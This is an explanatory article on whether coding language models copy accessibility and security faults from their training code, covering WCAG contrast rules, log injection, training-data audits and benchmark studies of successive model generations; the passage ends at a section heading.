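# Training coding models to follow accessibility and security standards that most existing code breaks

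## Two written standards and the code that breaks them

A coding model is a large language model that writes software. A developer asks it in ordinary language for a sign-up form or a login routine, and it returns code that often runs on the first try. It learned to do this in its initial training on a corpus of existing code and text. The code comes largely from public repositories and web pages.

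Written standards cover much of what people ask coding models to build. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) set out what a web page needs for people with disabilities to use it. Secure-coding standards list the mistakes that let an outsider misuse a program. Both have existed for well over a decade, and programmers routinely break them. A model that imitates existing code well might therefore reproduce its faults, at least in its default output, meaning the code it writes when the request doesn't mention accessibility or security. Developers have tried training models to follow the standards, stating the standards in the prompt, and running a checking tool on the finished code so that the model can fix the problems the tool finds.

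Accessibility and security are different specialities, but the person who asked for the code usually won't notice faults in either. Pale grey text looks elegant to a developer with good eyesight and a new monitor, and a login page that an attacker can abuse still logs honest users in.

### WCAG, with one rule worked through

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which maintains the web's technical standards, publishes WCAG. Version 2.0 dates from 2008, version 2.1 from 2018 and the current version, 2.2, from October 2023, according to e-Include's *WCAG 2.2 explained*. Each version builds on the last, so a page that meets 2.2 also meets the older two. Version 2.2 added nine requirements, including some on touch input.

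The document has four principles at the top (content should be perceivable, operable, understandable and robust), thirteen guidelines beneath them, and beneath those the success criteria, each of which sets a single requirement. W3C's *Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) 2.2* (2021), a draft of the current version, describes the criteria as testable statements that do not depend on any one technology. Advice on how to satisfy them in HTML or anything else is in separate documents, and a page author can ignore it if the page meets the criterion another way.

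Every criterion is assigned Level A, AA or AAA. Level A covers the most basic needs, and Level AA covers what Britain's Department for Education calls the biggest and most common barriers. Most laws and policies require AA, which includes everything in A. Level AAA is the strictest, and few organisations adopt all of it. W3C cautions against making AAA a policy for entire sites because some kinds of content cannot meet all of its criteria, according to a summary from UT Southwestern, a medical centre in Texas.

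WCAG conformance is all or nothing, and it applies to whole pages. The Department for Education gives the example of a page that embeds a chart from another program. If the chart is inaccessible, the page does not conform. Where several pages make up one process, such as a five-step application form, all of them have to conform. According to a W3C guide to evaluation, nobody can claim conformance for a website after testing only a sample of its pages, because the untested pages may contain errors. In research on coding models, a generated page that passes 90% of the checks therefore still fails WCAG.

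Criterion 1.4.3, Contrast (Minimum), is a Level AA requirement that comes down to arithmetic. Ordinary text must have a contrast ratio of at least 4.5:1 against its background. W3C's *Technique G18* gives the calculation. A screen colour has a red, a green and a blue channel, each a whole number from 0 to 255. Divide each number by 255 to get a value *c* between 0 and 1, then convert it to a measure of emitted light:

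$$C = \frac{c}{12.92} \ \text{ if } c \le 0.04045, \qquad C = \left(\frac{c + 0.055}{1.055}\right)^{2.4} \ \text{ otherwise}$$

Call the three results R, G and B. The relative luminance of the colour is their weighted sum:

$$L = 0.2126R + 0.7152G + 0.0722B$$

The contrast ratio then compares the lighter of two colours, with luminance L1, to the darker, with luminance L2:

$$\frac{L_1 + 0.05}{L_2 + 0.05}$$

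White has a luminance of 1 and black a luminance of 0, so the scale runs from 1:1 to 1.05/0.05, or 21:1. The weights reflect how strongly the eye responds to each channel. As a result, pure green text on a white background has a contrast ratio of only 1.4:1, while pure blue text has a ratio of 8.6:1, according to WebAIM's *Contrast and Color Accessibility*, a guide from an accessibility group at Utah State University.

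Web designers often pick #999999, a light grey, for captions. Each pair of hexadecimal digits stands for 153, so all three channels have *c* = 153/255 = 0.6. The conversion gives ((0.6 + 0.055)/1.055)^2.4, or about 0.319, which is also the luminance because the three weights add up to 1. Against white the ratio is 1.05/0.369, about 2.85:1, so the text fails. The darker grey #767676 has *c* = 118/255 = 0.463 and a luminance of about 0.181, so it barely passes, with a ratio of 1.05/0.231, about 4.54:1. Hardly anyone could tell it by eye from the next lighter grey, #777777, which fails because its ratio is 4.47:1 by WebAIM's reckoning and the criterion does not allow rounding up.

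The 4.5:1 threshold is based on eyesight. An older ANSI standard set 3:1 as the minimum for people with typical vision. People with 20/40 vision, who must stand at 20 feet to read what others read at 40, lose contrast sensitivity by a factor of about 1.5. W3C's *Contrast (Enhanced)* multiplies 3 by 1.5 to get 4.5, and uses the same reasoning for 20/80 vision to get the stricter AAA threshold of 7:1. W3C's *Understanding SC 1.4.3 Contrast (Minimum) (Level AA)* says the aim is for people with moderately low vision to be able to read the text without special software.

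Large text (24 pixels and up, or about 18.7 pixels if bold) needs a contrast ratio of only 3:1, which #999999 still misses. Logos, decoration and greyed-out buttons have no contrast requirement, so applying even this mechanical rule takes some judgement about what a piece of text is for.

Meeting one rule can also make another harder to meet. If a designer removes the underline from links inside a paragraph, criterion 1.4.1 applies, and the link colour needs 3:1 contrast with the surrounding text as well as 4.5:1 with the background. Keeping the underline avoids the extra requirement. WebAIM tries to meet both minimums with dark grey text at 13.6:1 on white. One blue has enough contrast with the background but is too close to the text, and a slightly lighter blue that fixes this no longer has enough contrast with the background. The link's two ratios multiply to 13.6 and the two minimums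 multiply to 13.5, so almost no colour meets both.

US and EU laws rely on WCAG. The Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) gives US state and local governments with populations of 50,000 or more until April 26, 2027 to meet WCAG 2.1 at Level AA, and smaller governments and special districts until April 26, 2028. The European Union's Accessibility Act has applied to a range of products and services since June 28, 2025. Companies can show that they comply by meeting EN 301 549, a technical standard whose version in force builds on WCAG 2.1. Ireland's National Disability Authority (2026) expects a version built on WCAG 2.2 to take legal effect on December 16, 2026.

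### Secure-coding standards and a forged log entry

Security guidance is spread across several overlapping documents with different purposes, rather than collected in one like WCAG. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which the American non-profit MITRE runs with a community of contributors, is a numbered catalogue of the types of mistake that programmers make. A vulnerability is an exploitable instance of one of these mistakes in a particular product. The OWASP Top 10, from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a short, periodically revised list of the most serious categories of risk in web applications. The CERT coding standards, from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, are the closest to a rulebook, with guidance on what programmers should do and avoid in a given language.

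Log injection appears in all three. MITRE's catalogue entry for it, *CWE-117*, lists CERT's Java rule IDS03-J as an exact match. That rule forbids logging unsanitized user input. The entry also places log injection under the Top 10's 2025 category for logging and alerting failures.

The mistake is easy to make. Most server programs keep a log, a text file to which they add a line whenever something notable happens, and investigators read it after a break-in. OpenSSF's *CWE-117*, a page in the Open Source Security Foundation's guide for Python programmers, has a function that records failed logins with this line:

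```python
logging.warning("User login failed for: '%s'", user)
```

Python replaces the `%s` with whatever the visitor typed as a username. If the visitor types "guest", the log gains one line about guest. If the visitor instead submits "guest", a closing quotation mark, a line break, and text in the exact format of a log entry reporting a failed login by "administrator", Python writes all of it to the log. The log now has two entries, and nothing in the file shows that the second is false. In MITRE's Java example, the same technique produces a record of a logout that never happened. An attacker can use such entries to hide their own activity or to incriminate somebody else. If another program processes the log automatically, a malformed entry can make the file unusable, and in the worst case the attacker can make that program run commands.

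Writing `%r` instead of `'%s'` prevents this. Python then prints the line break as the two visible characters `\n`, so the whole malicious string stays on one line and looks odd. OpenSSF's corrected version also checks the username first. It allows up to 64 characters, which must be letters, digits or a few punctuation marks, and logs anything else as a rejected attempt. MITRE likewise recommends listing what is acceptable, because a list of forbidden characters will probably miss one.

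The faulty and corrected functions behave the same in ordinary use because honest users do not put line breaks in their usernames. A programmer could therefore test the faulty version extensively with realistic names and find nothing wrong.

Whether a line of code counts as a weakness also depends on its context. Logging a username is harmless if the program chose the name from a fixed list, but dangerous if the name arrived over the internet. CWE also has no equivalent of WCAG's Level AA, a threshold at which a whole program conforms. Both facts make it harder to measure how well programmers avoid weaknesses.

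### How far practice departs from the standards

Every year since 2019, WebAIM has run its accessibility checker, WAVE, over the home pages of the million most popular websites. *This, Still Not for Everyone* (Ott, 2026) reports that the February 2026 scan detected WCAG failures on 95.9% of them. The average page had 56.1 errors, according to WebAIM's *Tolerating Inaccessibility*. A year earlier, WebAIM (2025) found failures on 94.8% of pages and an average of 51 errors per page.

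The failure rate has changed little since the first scan in 2019, which found 97.8%. The 2026 result is also nearly the same as that of 2024 (95.9% and 56.8 errors), so the apparent progress of 2025 lasted one year. Ott suggests that a statistician would call the latest rise normal variation. With a million pages, chance alone cannot shift the rate by a whole percentage point, but the ranking that supplies the list of sites changes from year to year, which might account for some of the rise.

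Six kinds of error, none of them subtle, make up 96% of what WAVE detects, and they have been the same six throughout.

| Failure | Share of home pages, 2025 | Share of home pages, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Low-contrast text | 79.1% | 83.9% |
| Images without alternative text | 55.5% | 53.1% |
| Form fields without labels | 48.2% | 51% |
| Empty links | 45.4% | 46.3% |
| Empty buttons | 29.6% | 30.6% |
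| No language stated for the page | 15.8% | 13.5% |

A screen reader is software that reads a page aloud to a blind user, and alternative text is the written description it speaks in place of an image. An "empty" link or button has no text for the screen reader to speak, typically because it contains only an icon. Low-contrast text is by far the most common failure. In 2025, the average home page had 29.6 pieces of text below the contrast threshold.

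Part of the increase in errors comes from pages getting bigger. The average home page had 1,257 elements in 2025 and, according to Cutmore's *The WebAIM Million Report 2026*, 1,437 in 2026. Errors per element fell slightly, from about 4.1% to 3.9%. WebAIM warns against reading much into this ratio, because developers can lower it by adding invisible container elements, and users encounter the errors regardless.

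The 2025 report also covers ARIA, a set of HTML attributes that describe an element's role and behaviour to screen readers. A developer who builds a menu out of generic boxes, for example, can use ARIA to identify it as a menu. Pages with ARIA averaged 57 errors, compared with 27 on pages without it. WebAIM notes that pages with ARIA are also more complex, so the attributes may not be the cause. But 35% of the ARIA menus in the sample did create barriers, because they lacked markup or behaviour that a menu needs. The amount of ARIA on home pages grew by another 27% in the year to 2026. Anyone who learned web development from these pages would see a lot of accessibility markup, much of it wrong.

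Error counts vary widely between sites. In 2025, addresses ending in .gov averaged 19.6 errors and shopping sites 71.2, and nearly a quarter of all pages had five errors or fewer. Competent examples are therefore numerous, even if flawless ones are rare. The scan is also a limited guide to what models learn from, because it covers popular home pages, while a training corpus also includes code repositories, tutorials and other material. And WAVE detects only the errors that can be found automatically, so the true rate of conformance is lower than 4.1%.

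No comparable figure exists for security. The closest are counts of reported vulnerabilities. GCVE's *Improper Output Neutralization for Logs*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists 241 that cite CWE-117. That count doesn't show how many programs write to logs, or how many of those do it badly without anyone having filed a report. The label is also applied loosely. One of the 241, in the cloud-storage software OpenStack Swift, concerns secret web addresses that leaked into a log, which is a different problem from forging log entries. MITRE lists the prevalence of the weakness as "Undetermined".

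The gap is understandable, because anyone can load a home page and test exactly what its visitors receive, while most companies keep their source code private. Firms that sell code scanning publish results across their customers' programs, but those customers are not a random sample. Code also has no natural unit for comparing security. A large application and a forty-line script both count as one program, and a rate per thousand lines would count a vulnerability in the login page the same as one in a forgotten test file.

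The choice of tool matters even more. OpenSSF's page on log injection lists a rule for this weakness in the code scanner CodeQL but none in Bandit, a popular scanner for Python. A survey that relied on Bandit would therefore find no log injection in any Python project. WebAIM avoids such problems by using one checker on one kind of object and counting only errors that are very likely to be real failures. For security, one can responsibly say only that the weaknesses in the catalogue keep turning up in released software, and that the measured rate varies with who is looking and how.

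### How a coding model is made and how people test its code

Training begins with the corpus. Engineers collect a very large quantity of code and text and split it into tokens, which are short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. The model reads a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next one. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, of which there may be hundreds of billions, so that the token that really came next would have received a higher probability. Over the whole corpus the procedure reduces this quantity:

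$$\text{loss} = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here *x_t* is the token at position *t*, and *p* is the probability the model assigned to it given everything before it.

The formula has no term for quality. Suppose, as an invented example, that in some kind of file nine out of ten programmers log the username raw and one escapes it. The model that minimises the loss gives the raw version a probability of 0.9, because that is the accurate prediction. The prediction also depends on context, so if the rest of the file is the work of a careful programmer, a capable model gives the escaped version a higher probability. The objective therefore rewards learning both ways of writing the line and how common each is in different contexts. How far the faults of real training sets carry over into generated code has to be measured.

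After this stage, a model can continue documents but is hard to instruct, so developers fine-tune it, which means training it further on chosen examples, preferences or rewards. They may show it requests paired with good answers, or collect judgements about which of two answers is better and train it towards the preferred kind. For code, they also use rewards. The model writes a program, a computer runs tests on it, and training strengthens whatever led to a pass. Those tests usually measure functional correctness, or whether the code does what the user asked. If no test includes a username with a line break, the faulty logging function earns the same reward as the corrected one. Developers could also use fine-tuning to teach the standard, by choosing examples that follow it or rewards that depend on it.

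Researchers mostly use automated tests to check whether the resulting code meets a standard, because they need to judge thousands of samples. Static analysis looks for faults in source code without running it. In the usual method described by MITRE, the tool models how data moves through the program, then searches for paths from a "source", where outside input comes in, to a "sink", where the data can do damage. In the Python example, the source is the username and the sink is the call that writes to the log. If nothing on the path between them neutralises line breaks, the tool raises a warning. It can cover a whole program this way, including parts that seldom run, but its results are predictions of what might happen and are sometimes wrong.

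A dynamic test runs the code and checks its behavior. To test for log injection, the tester would call the function with a username that contains a line break and count the log entries; two entries mean a failure. The code on OpenSSF's page in effect does this by passing the same malicious string to the faulty and corrected functions and printing the log from each. A failure is strong evidence of a flaw, but the test covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try.

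Accessibility checkers such as WAVE or axe-core work on the rendered page, because the colour of a caption may come from a style sheet in another file or from a script that runs after the page loads. Once a browser has assembled the page, the checker goes through its elements, computing contrast ratios and looking for images without alternative text or fields without labels. It can establish that an image has a description, but not whether the description is useful. A good part of WCAG similarly depends on judgements that a checker can't make.

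Any of these tests, used alone, can make a model look better than it is. An empty function has no security weaknesses, and a blank page has no contrast errors. Careful studies therefore report a joint score, the share of outputs that both work and pass the security or accessibility test.

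## Whether models copy the faults of their training code or outgrow them

A model might repeat the common faults in its training code, because they are likely continuations, or later training and general ability might make its code better than what it learned from. According to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), OpenAI's paper on its early coding model Codex, a model trained to predict the next token writes code "as similar as possible to its training distribution". OpenAI's researchers expected Codex to continue insecure code with more insecure code, even when it could do better, and to introduce some flaws after a clean prompt too. *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) made the same argument about GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant built on Codex, because Copilot offers the most likely completion, which may not be the best one.

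Copying in this sense is rarely word for word. OpenAI's researchers cite a study in which fewer than 0.1% of outputs matched snippets of the training data, and those that did were stock expressions of the programming language.

How often a fault reappears also depends on how the tool turns the model's probabilities into code. A setting called temperature, *T*, controls this. If the model gives option *i* the probability *p_i*, the tool picks it with probability

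$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At a sampling temperature (*T*) of 1, a model picks each option with the probability it predicts. Lower temperatures favour the more likely option. Suppose, to simplify, that a fault depends on one choice between two options, that 30% of the programmers in the corpus choose wrongly, and that the model's predictions match the corpus. At *T* = 0.2, a setting OpenAI used in testing Codex, the model picks the wrong option 1.4% of the time. If 70% of the programmers choose wrongly, that rises to 98.6%. Imitation alone can therefore remove most minority faults and make majority faults almost universal, so a model whose code is cleaner than its corpus has not necessarily learned the rule.

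### Known faults in public training data

Models can inherit faults from their training data only if it contains faulty code, and audits have found that it does. In *Cracks in The Stack*, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) examined The Stack v2, a large public dataset for training coding models. They used an archive of version histories from nearly all public open-source projects to check whether anyone had later changed each file. If a programmer's note on a later change cited a CVE, an entry in the public register of known vulnerabilities, they counted the older file as vulnerable. Among the 87 million files in the dataset's filtered edition, they found 19,944 such files and 6,947 different CVEs. Newer versions of outdated files had mostly been available for years when the dataset came out in 2024, with the median update dating from June 2020.

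That is about one file in 4,400. The method misses any flaw that nobody reported and any fix with no CVE number in its note, so the true share is probably higher. A looser search for words such as "fix" and "bug" suggests that about 1.5% of files were later repaired, mostly for ordinary bugs.

In *Quality In, Quality Out*, Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025) searched 4.4 million Python functions from an earlier version of The Stack for faults, using 686 rules in Semgrep, a static analysis tool. Semgrep flagged 4.98% of the functions. A fifth of those, or roughly 1% of all functions, had a security problem. Two of the researchers checked 400 warnings by hand and found that 97.75% were correct.

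Even a rate of one per cent could still cause trouble, because most functions can't contain most weaknesses. A function that sorts a list, for example, has no database query for an attacker to tamper with. Whether models inherit a fault depends on how common it is among the functions that face the risk, such as those that build a query from a visitor's input, and neither audit measured that. Jahanshahi and Mockus also acknowledge that they assumed, but did not test, that vulnerable files affect what models write.

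### Flawed prompts and the first study of Copilot

OpenAI's *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* tests whether flawed code in the prompt leads a model to write more flawed code. The researchers wrote subtly wrong solutions to 30 problems from HumanEval, a set of short Python problems with tests. They chose bugs common in real code, such as a loop that stops one step early. Then they gave Codex 158 problems, each preceded by three other problems with solutions that were either all correct or all subtly wrong.

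Codex wrote worse code when the examples in its prompt had bugs than when they were clean, and the gap widened as the models got bigger. Adding an instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little. Because the same model did better after clean examples, the researchers concluded that it could write better code than it produced after buggy ones. They thought it unlikely that the buggy examples had simply confused the model, because GitHub is full of similar code.

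In about 30,000 samples responding to requests for encryption keys and settings, Codex models of every size often chose options that cryptographers reject, such as RSA keys shorter than 2,048 bits. The larger models were not clearly better.

Later studies of ordinary bugs suggest the same. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (Guo et al., 2025) found that in bug-prone code, models were about as likely to write the buggy version as the correct one. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) put a single potential bug into the unfinished code, and the pass rate of one model, CodeGen-2B-mono, fell by more than half. This is weaker evidence of imitation, because a model can continue sensibly from faulty code and still end up with a program that fails.

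In the first systematic test of security, Pearce and colleagues wrote 89 unfinished programs and had Copilot complete each one up to 25 times. Of these, 71 targeted weaknesses on MITRE's 2021 list of the most dangerous ones. The other 18 were hardware designs targeting six weaknesses the researchers chose themselves, because MITRE had no such list for hardware. Using the code scanner CodeQL and manual review, they found about 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs vulnerable. The rate was 19% for cross-site scripting, where an attacker's script runs in another visitor's browser, and 60% for path traversal, where a request reaches files outside the permitted folder. Copilot also often suggested storing passwords with MD5, an outdated algorithm that is unsafe for that purpose.

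The 40% figure doesn't estimate how often Copilot's everyday suggestions were insecure, because the researchers designed each scenario so that a simple working answer could contain the weakness, and they took some scenarios from CodeQL's documentation. They also didn't check whether the programs worked.

A smaller experiment in the same study is more informative about inheritance. It kept one task, removing an email address from a database, and varied the rest of the file. It tested for SQL injection, in which a visitor's input changes the meaning of a database query. With the original file, 6 of 25 suggestions were vulnerable. That fell to 0 of 18 when a safe database function was added to the file, and rose to 17 of 18 when an unsafe one was added instead. Other changes, such as misspelt comments or a different author's name, gave between 4 and 13 vulnerable suggestions out of about 25,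 and adding the words "in a secure manner" gave 10. Many of these differences could be chance.

Copilot thus matched the coding practices in the file it was given, as the first view predicts. But it usually wrote a safe query without any help.

### Ten websites rewritten by models

In 2021, OpenAI's researchers thought future models might learn to write more secure code than the average developer, though they called this far from certain. Human and model code have been compared directly on accessibility.

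In *Human or LLM?*, Suh, Tafreshipour and colleagues (2025) studied ten active websites with public source code, including those of the programming tools Django, Node.js and Flutter. They identified 1,716 usable files that affect what visitors see and analysed a sample of 473. The models were GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder.

One copy of a model summarised each block of the original code in words. A separate copy wrote new code from the summary without seeing the original. No prompt mentioned accessibility. The researchers rendered the pages with the new code, confirmed by eye that they kept their structure, and ran two accessibility checkers on them, IBM's AChecker and QualWeb. They then calculated an inaccessibility rate, which is the number of elements with a violation divided by the number that could have one.

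| | Human code | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| AChecker: average inaccessibility rate | 0.425 | 0.347 | 0.348 |
| AChecker: sites where the model beat the human code | | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| QualWeb: average inaccessibility rate | 0.125 | 0.105 | 0.113 |
| QualWeb: sites where the model beat the human code | | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Both models did better on average, but most of the difference comes from a few sites. On AChecker, two sites, Flutter and Foundation, account for about four-fifths of each model's advantage. On QualWeb, Qwen's advantage disappears without Flutter. One colour in a style sheet can set the contrast of hundreds of elements, which may be why the rates vary so much from site to site.

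Contrast made up 80% of the violations that AChecker found, and the models did much better on it than the human developers. GPT-4o's rate of contrast violations was nearly 49% lower than the human code's, and its rate of alternative-text faults was over 70% lower. The human developers did better on ARIA, and they also did better than GPT-4o on labels for graphics, clarity of link text, and titles for embedded frames. Qwen was better than GPT-4o at keeping ARIA identifiers unique, but did poorly at matching a control's spoken name to its visible label. In QualWeb's checks, both models did worse than the humans at organising headings, marking up table headers, and setting font sizes in scalable units.

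The models may have learned their ARIA errors from human code, since WebAIM's scans show that much of the ARIA on real pages is wrong. But the models improved on the human code's contrast, even though low contrast is the most common fault on real home pages. The temperature example suggests a possible reason. One pale caption is enough to put a page in WebAIM's count, so most pages can have the fault while most of their text is fine. A model that imitates typical text would then produce good contrast without knowing the rule. The ARIA errors may also have arisen because the models rewrote the pages block by block, which makes it hard to follow the several ARIA rules that require a label or identifier to be unique on the page.

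Both models may have trained on the original sites. Suh and colleagues checked for this with two projects that began after the models' training data ended. The models' code again had lower inaccessibility rates (0.147 and 0.155) than the human code (0.225). But this check used FeedA11y, their method for repairing generated code, so it doesn't show that the models' unaided code would also have been better. The summaries could also have carried over accessibility details from the originals, such as the fact that an image has a description.

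### Whether models lack the rule or fail to apply it

A model that writes faulty code may never have learned the rule it breaks, or it may apply the rule only when something in the prompt calls for it. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* counts a model as capable of something if a different prompt or a little extra training brings it out. By this test, Copilot can avoid SQL injection, since it wrote no vulnerable queries when given a safe example.

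*An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026) tested whether models' confidence in the security of their own code was well calibrated. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the programs it rates 80% likely to be secure are secure. The researchers gave 100 Python tasks to GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.0-Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next, and collected 20 programs per task from each model at each of six temperatures, or 36,000 in all. They then asked each model, in a separate request, for the probability that its program was secure. A program counted as secure only if it passed the functional tests and withstood the attack tests, so the secure rate measures both correctness and security.

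To measure calibration, the researchers sorted the programs into ten bins by stated confidence and computed the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{n_i}{N}\,\lvert \text{acc}_i - \text{conf}_i \rvert$$

Here *n_i* is the number of programs in bin *i*, *N* is the total, acc*_i* is the share of programs in the bin that were secure, and conf*_i* is the model's average stated confidence for those programs. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0, while one that is always certain but right only 20% of the time scores 0.8.

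| Model | Secure programs | Calibration error | Calibration error, working programs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12–15% | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 16–17% | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 5–7% | 0.41 | 0.29 |

All three models were overconfident, partly because the prompt told them to assume that their programs passed the functional tests, while the scoring treated every broken program as insecure. Leaving out the broken programs removes about a third of the error. It is less clear how often the models were confidently wrong, because the paper gives two sets of figures for the share of programs that a model rated at least 80% likely to be secure but that were insecure. The shares are 34%, 18% and 38% in the main results, and 17%, 10% and 9% in a later comparison. None of the three models is among the strongest of 2026, so the exact levels may not apply to those.

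The models were even worse at judging whether their programs worked than whether they were secure. In the paper's direct comparison, GPT-4o-mini's calibration error was about 0.57 for function and 0.41 for security. Siddiq and colleagues conclude that hidden details of the environment where the code runs cause most of the miscalibration, more than weak security knowledge does. Their measure can't establish that, because a model that gave every program a 15% chance of being secure would score almost perfectly if about 15% of its programs were secure, even if it couldn't distinguish them from the insecure ones.

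The repair experiments are better evidence of what the models know. When the models got suspect programs back with a request to fix any vulnerabilities, none of them fixed a flaw that required replacing an unsafe function. A second prompt named some unsafe functions and explicitly allowed the models to replace them. With that prompt, GPT-4o-mini removed 35% of the vulnerabilities and Gemini 42%, but Qwen removed less than 1%. Two of the three models could therefore produce safer alternatives that they had not used before. However, the second prompt supplied part of the rule by naming the functions, and many of the rewritten programs no longer worked.

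A model's token probabilities don't reveal security flaws. When Siddiq and colleagues used them as a measure of confidence, the calibration error was about 0.8 for both GPT-4o-mini and Gemini. *SPLASH* (2026) helps explain why. It studies programs that pass every functional test but fail at least one security test, and measures the model's uncertainty about each program with the training loss formula, averaged over the program's tokens. This uncertainty is lower the more typical the code is for the model, whether or not an attacker could exploit it. The insecure programs tended to have low uncertainty and to recur across samples, as one would expect if the insecure version is the common one.

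### Separating copying from other causes

Models that make the same mistakes as human programmers did not necessarily learn them from human code. A library may make the unsafe option the easiest for everybody. An example in the prompt may introduce the fault, as the unsafe function did in the Copilot experiment. Each of the 100 tasks in the calibration study targets a particular weakness, so human programmers would probably write some insecure code for them too. Many faults are omissions. A request for a login page doesn't specify a check for line breaks in usernames, so a programmer or model that does only what was requested will leave it out, whatever code they learned from.

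Models also make mistakes that are rare in their training code. Improta and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct-1.3B, on the 4.4 million functions they had audited. Maintainability problems made up about 20% of the faults in the training code but 65% of those in the model's output. The increase came mostly from method calls without parentheses and `if` statements whose two branches did the same thing.

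To isolate the effect of faults in the training code, researchers would train the same model twice, on corpora that differ only in those faults, and test both versions with the same neutral prompts, libraries and benchmark.

Improta and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a model on a full set of functions and a second copy on the 4.16 million that remained after they removed every function Semgrep had flagged or could not parse. They then had both copies write the same 551,641 functions. Semgrep flagged 5.85% of the first copy's functions and 2.16% of the second's. The first copy solved 51% of the HumanEval problems and the second solved 50%, so the filtering did not make the model noticeably less capable. In response to one request for a column of hashed vehicle listings, the first copy used MD5 and the second used SHA-256, which Semgrep recommends.

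The paper's breakdown implies that security problems fell by 45%, from about 5,000 to about 2,800, while problems of all kinds fell by 69%.

This is good evidence that some of the faults come from the training code. But Semgrep both cleaned the data and judged the results, so the second copy may still have faults that no Semgrep rule describes. Both copies had also had the same initial training on 2 trillion tokens, which the researchers could not inspect. The faults that remained in the second copy's output could come from that training, or from something other than copying.

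A stricter experiment would clean the corpus before the initial training and use a different tool to judge the output. It would also replace each faulty function with a corrected one, because deleting the function also removes an example of the task. The version histories that Jahanshahi and Mockus used could supply many of the corrections. Repeating the comparison after the usual fine-tuning would show whether that training removes the difference. Nobody appears to have done this with a large model, or run even the smaller experiment on web pages.

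## Whether newer models write secure code without being asked

A model that understands programs better should also be better at spotting how someone could attack them, so newer models might write more secure code even if their developers never train for security. To test this, researchers have to give successive models the same tasks without mentioning security, then attack the code they write.

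*CWEVAL* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark suited to this question. CWEval has 119 tasks in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python, covering 31 weaknesses from the CWE catalogue. In each task, the model gets the top of a source file, with the imports, the function's signature and a comment describing what the function should do, and writes the rest. One set of tests checks that the function works, and another runs it on an input designed to trigger the weakness. For example, a function that unpacks archives has to handle ordinary archives and also safely handle one whose file paths lead outside the destination folder.

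### Thirty-two models on the same tasks

*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) used CWEval to test three successive versions from each of seven model families. Google and OpenAI keep their models' weights private, while Qwen, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax publish theirs. The study also included smaller, cheaper variants of the flagship models where they existed, bringing the total to 32 models. Each model wrote 100 programs per task, for a total of 380,800.

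The researchers used two measures. Suppose a model writes 100 programs, of which 90 work and 75 both work and resist the attack. The functionality-security gap is 90% minus 75%, or 15 points. The conditional vulnerability rate is the share of working programs that fail the security test, which is 15/90, or 16.7%. With *p* working programs, of which *b* are also secure, the rate is

$$\text{CVR} = \frac{p - b}{p}$$

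The two measures can lead to different conclusions about the same model. Gemini 1.5 Pro, from early 2024, wrote working code 69% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 2026, did so 94% of the time. The share of programs that both worked and were secure rose from about 38% to 66%, so the gap between the two rates barely changed, from about 31 points to 28. But the share of working programs that were vulnerable fell from about 45% (31 out of 69) to about 30% (28 out of 94). The gap alone understates Google's progress because a model that gets more programs to work also has more programs that can count as working but insecure.

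Santos de Moura and colleagues also calculated what happens when a user can draw 50 programs and keep the best. If *b* of the *n* = 100 programs for a task are good, the chance that a random selection of *k* contains at least one good program is

$$1 - \binom{n-b}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If five of 100 programs are good, the chance of getting at least one good program is 5% in a single attempt and 97% in 50. The first figure reflects what a developer typically gets, and the second shows whether the model ever writes a secure version.

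| Family | First and newest flagship | Change in gap, one attempt (points) | Change in gap, 50 attempts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, GPT-5.6 Sol | −17.5 | −14.8 |
| DeepSeek | V3, V4 Pro | −9.4 | −16.0 |
| MiniMax | M2.1, M3 | −5.6 | −8.5 |
| Qwen | Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 | −5.0 | −3.3 (not significant) |
| Z.ai | GLM 4.5, GLM 5.2 | −4.6 | −7.7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2, Kimi K2.7 Code | −3.7 | no significant change |
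| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.7 (not significant) | −10.7 |

In every family, the newest flagship wrote working, secure code more often than the first one did. But even the newest flagships did so on only 13% (GPT-5.6 Sol) to 28% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of single attempts. The families' improvements are hard to compare because OpenAI's three versions span more than two years and MiniMax's span less than six months.

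Progress was also uneven. OpenAI's family improved the most, but it had made all of its gains by August 2025. Its gap fell from about 30 points with GPT-4o to about 10 with GPT-5 that month, and was 13 with GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. On the 50-attempt measure, the middle versions from Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot did worse than their first versions, but later versions recovered.

In most of the 22 comparisons between a smaller model and its flagship, the smaller model was not statistically significantly worse. Nine comparisons showed a significant difference, and the smaller model had the wider gap in eight of them. The exception was Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had a narrower gap than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

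CWEval was public before most of these models appeared, so its tasks and reference solutions may have been in their training data. That could have inflated any of the improvements in the newer models' scores, but it can't explain the weaknesses they still have.

### Faults that stayed and faults that came back

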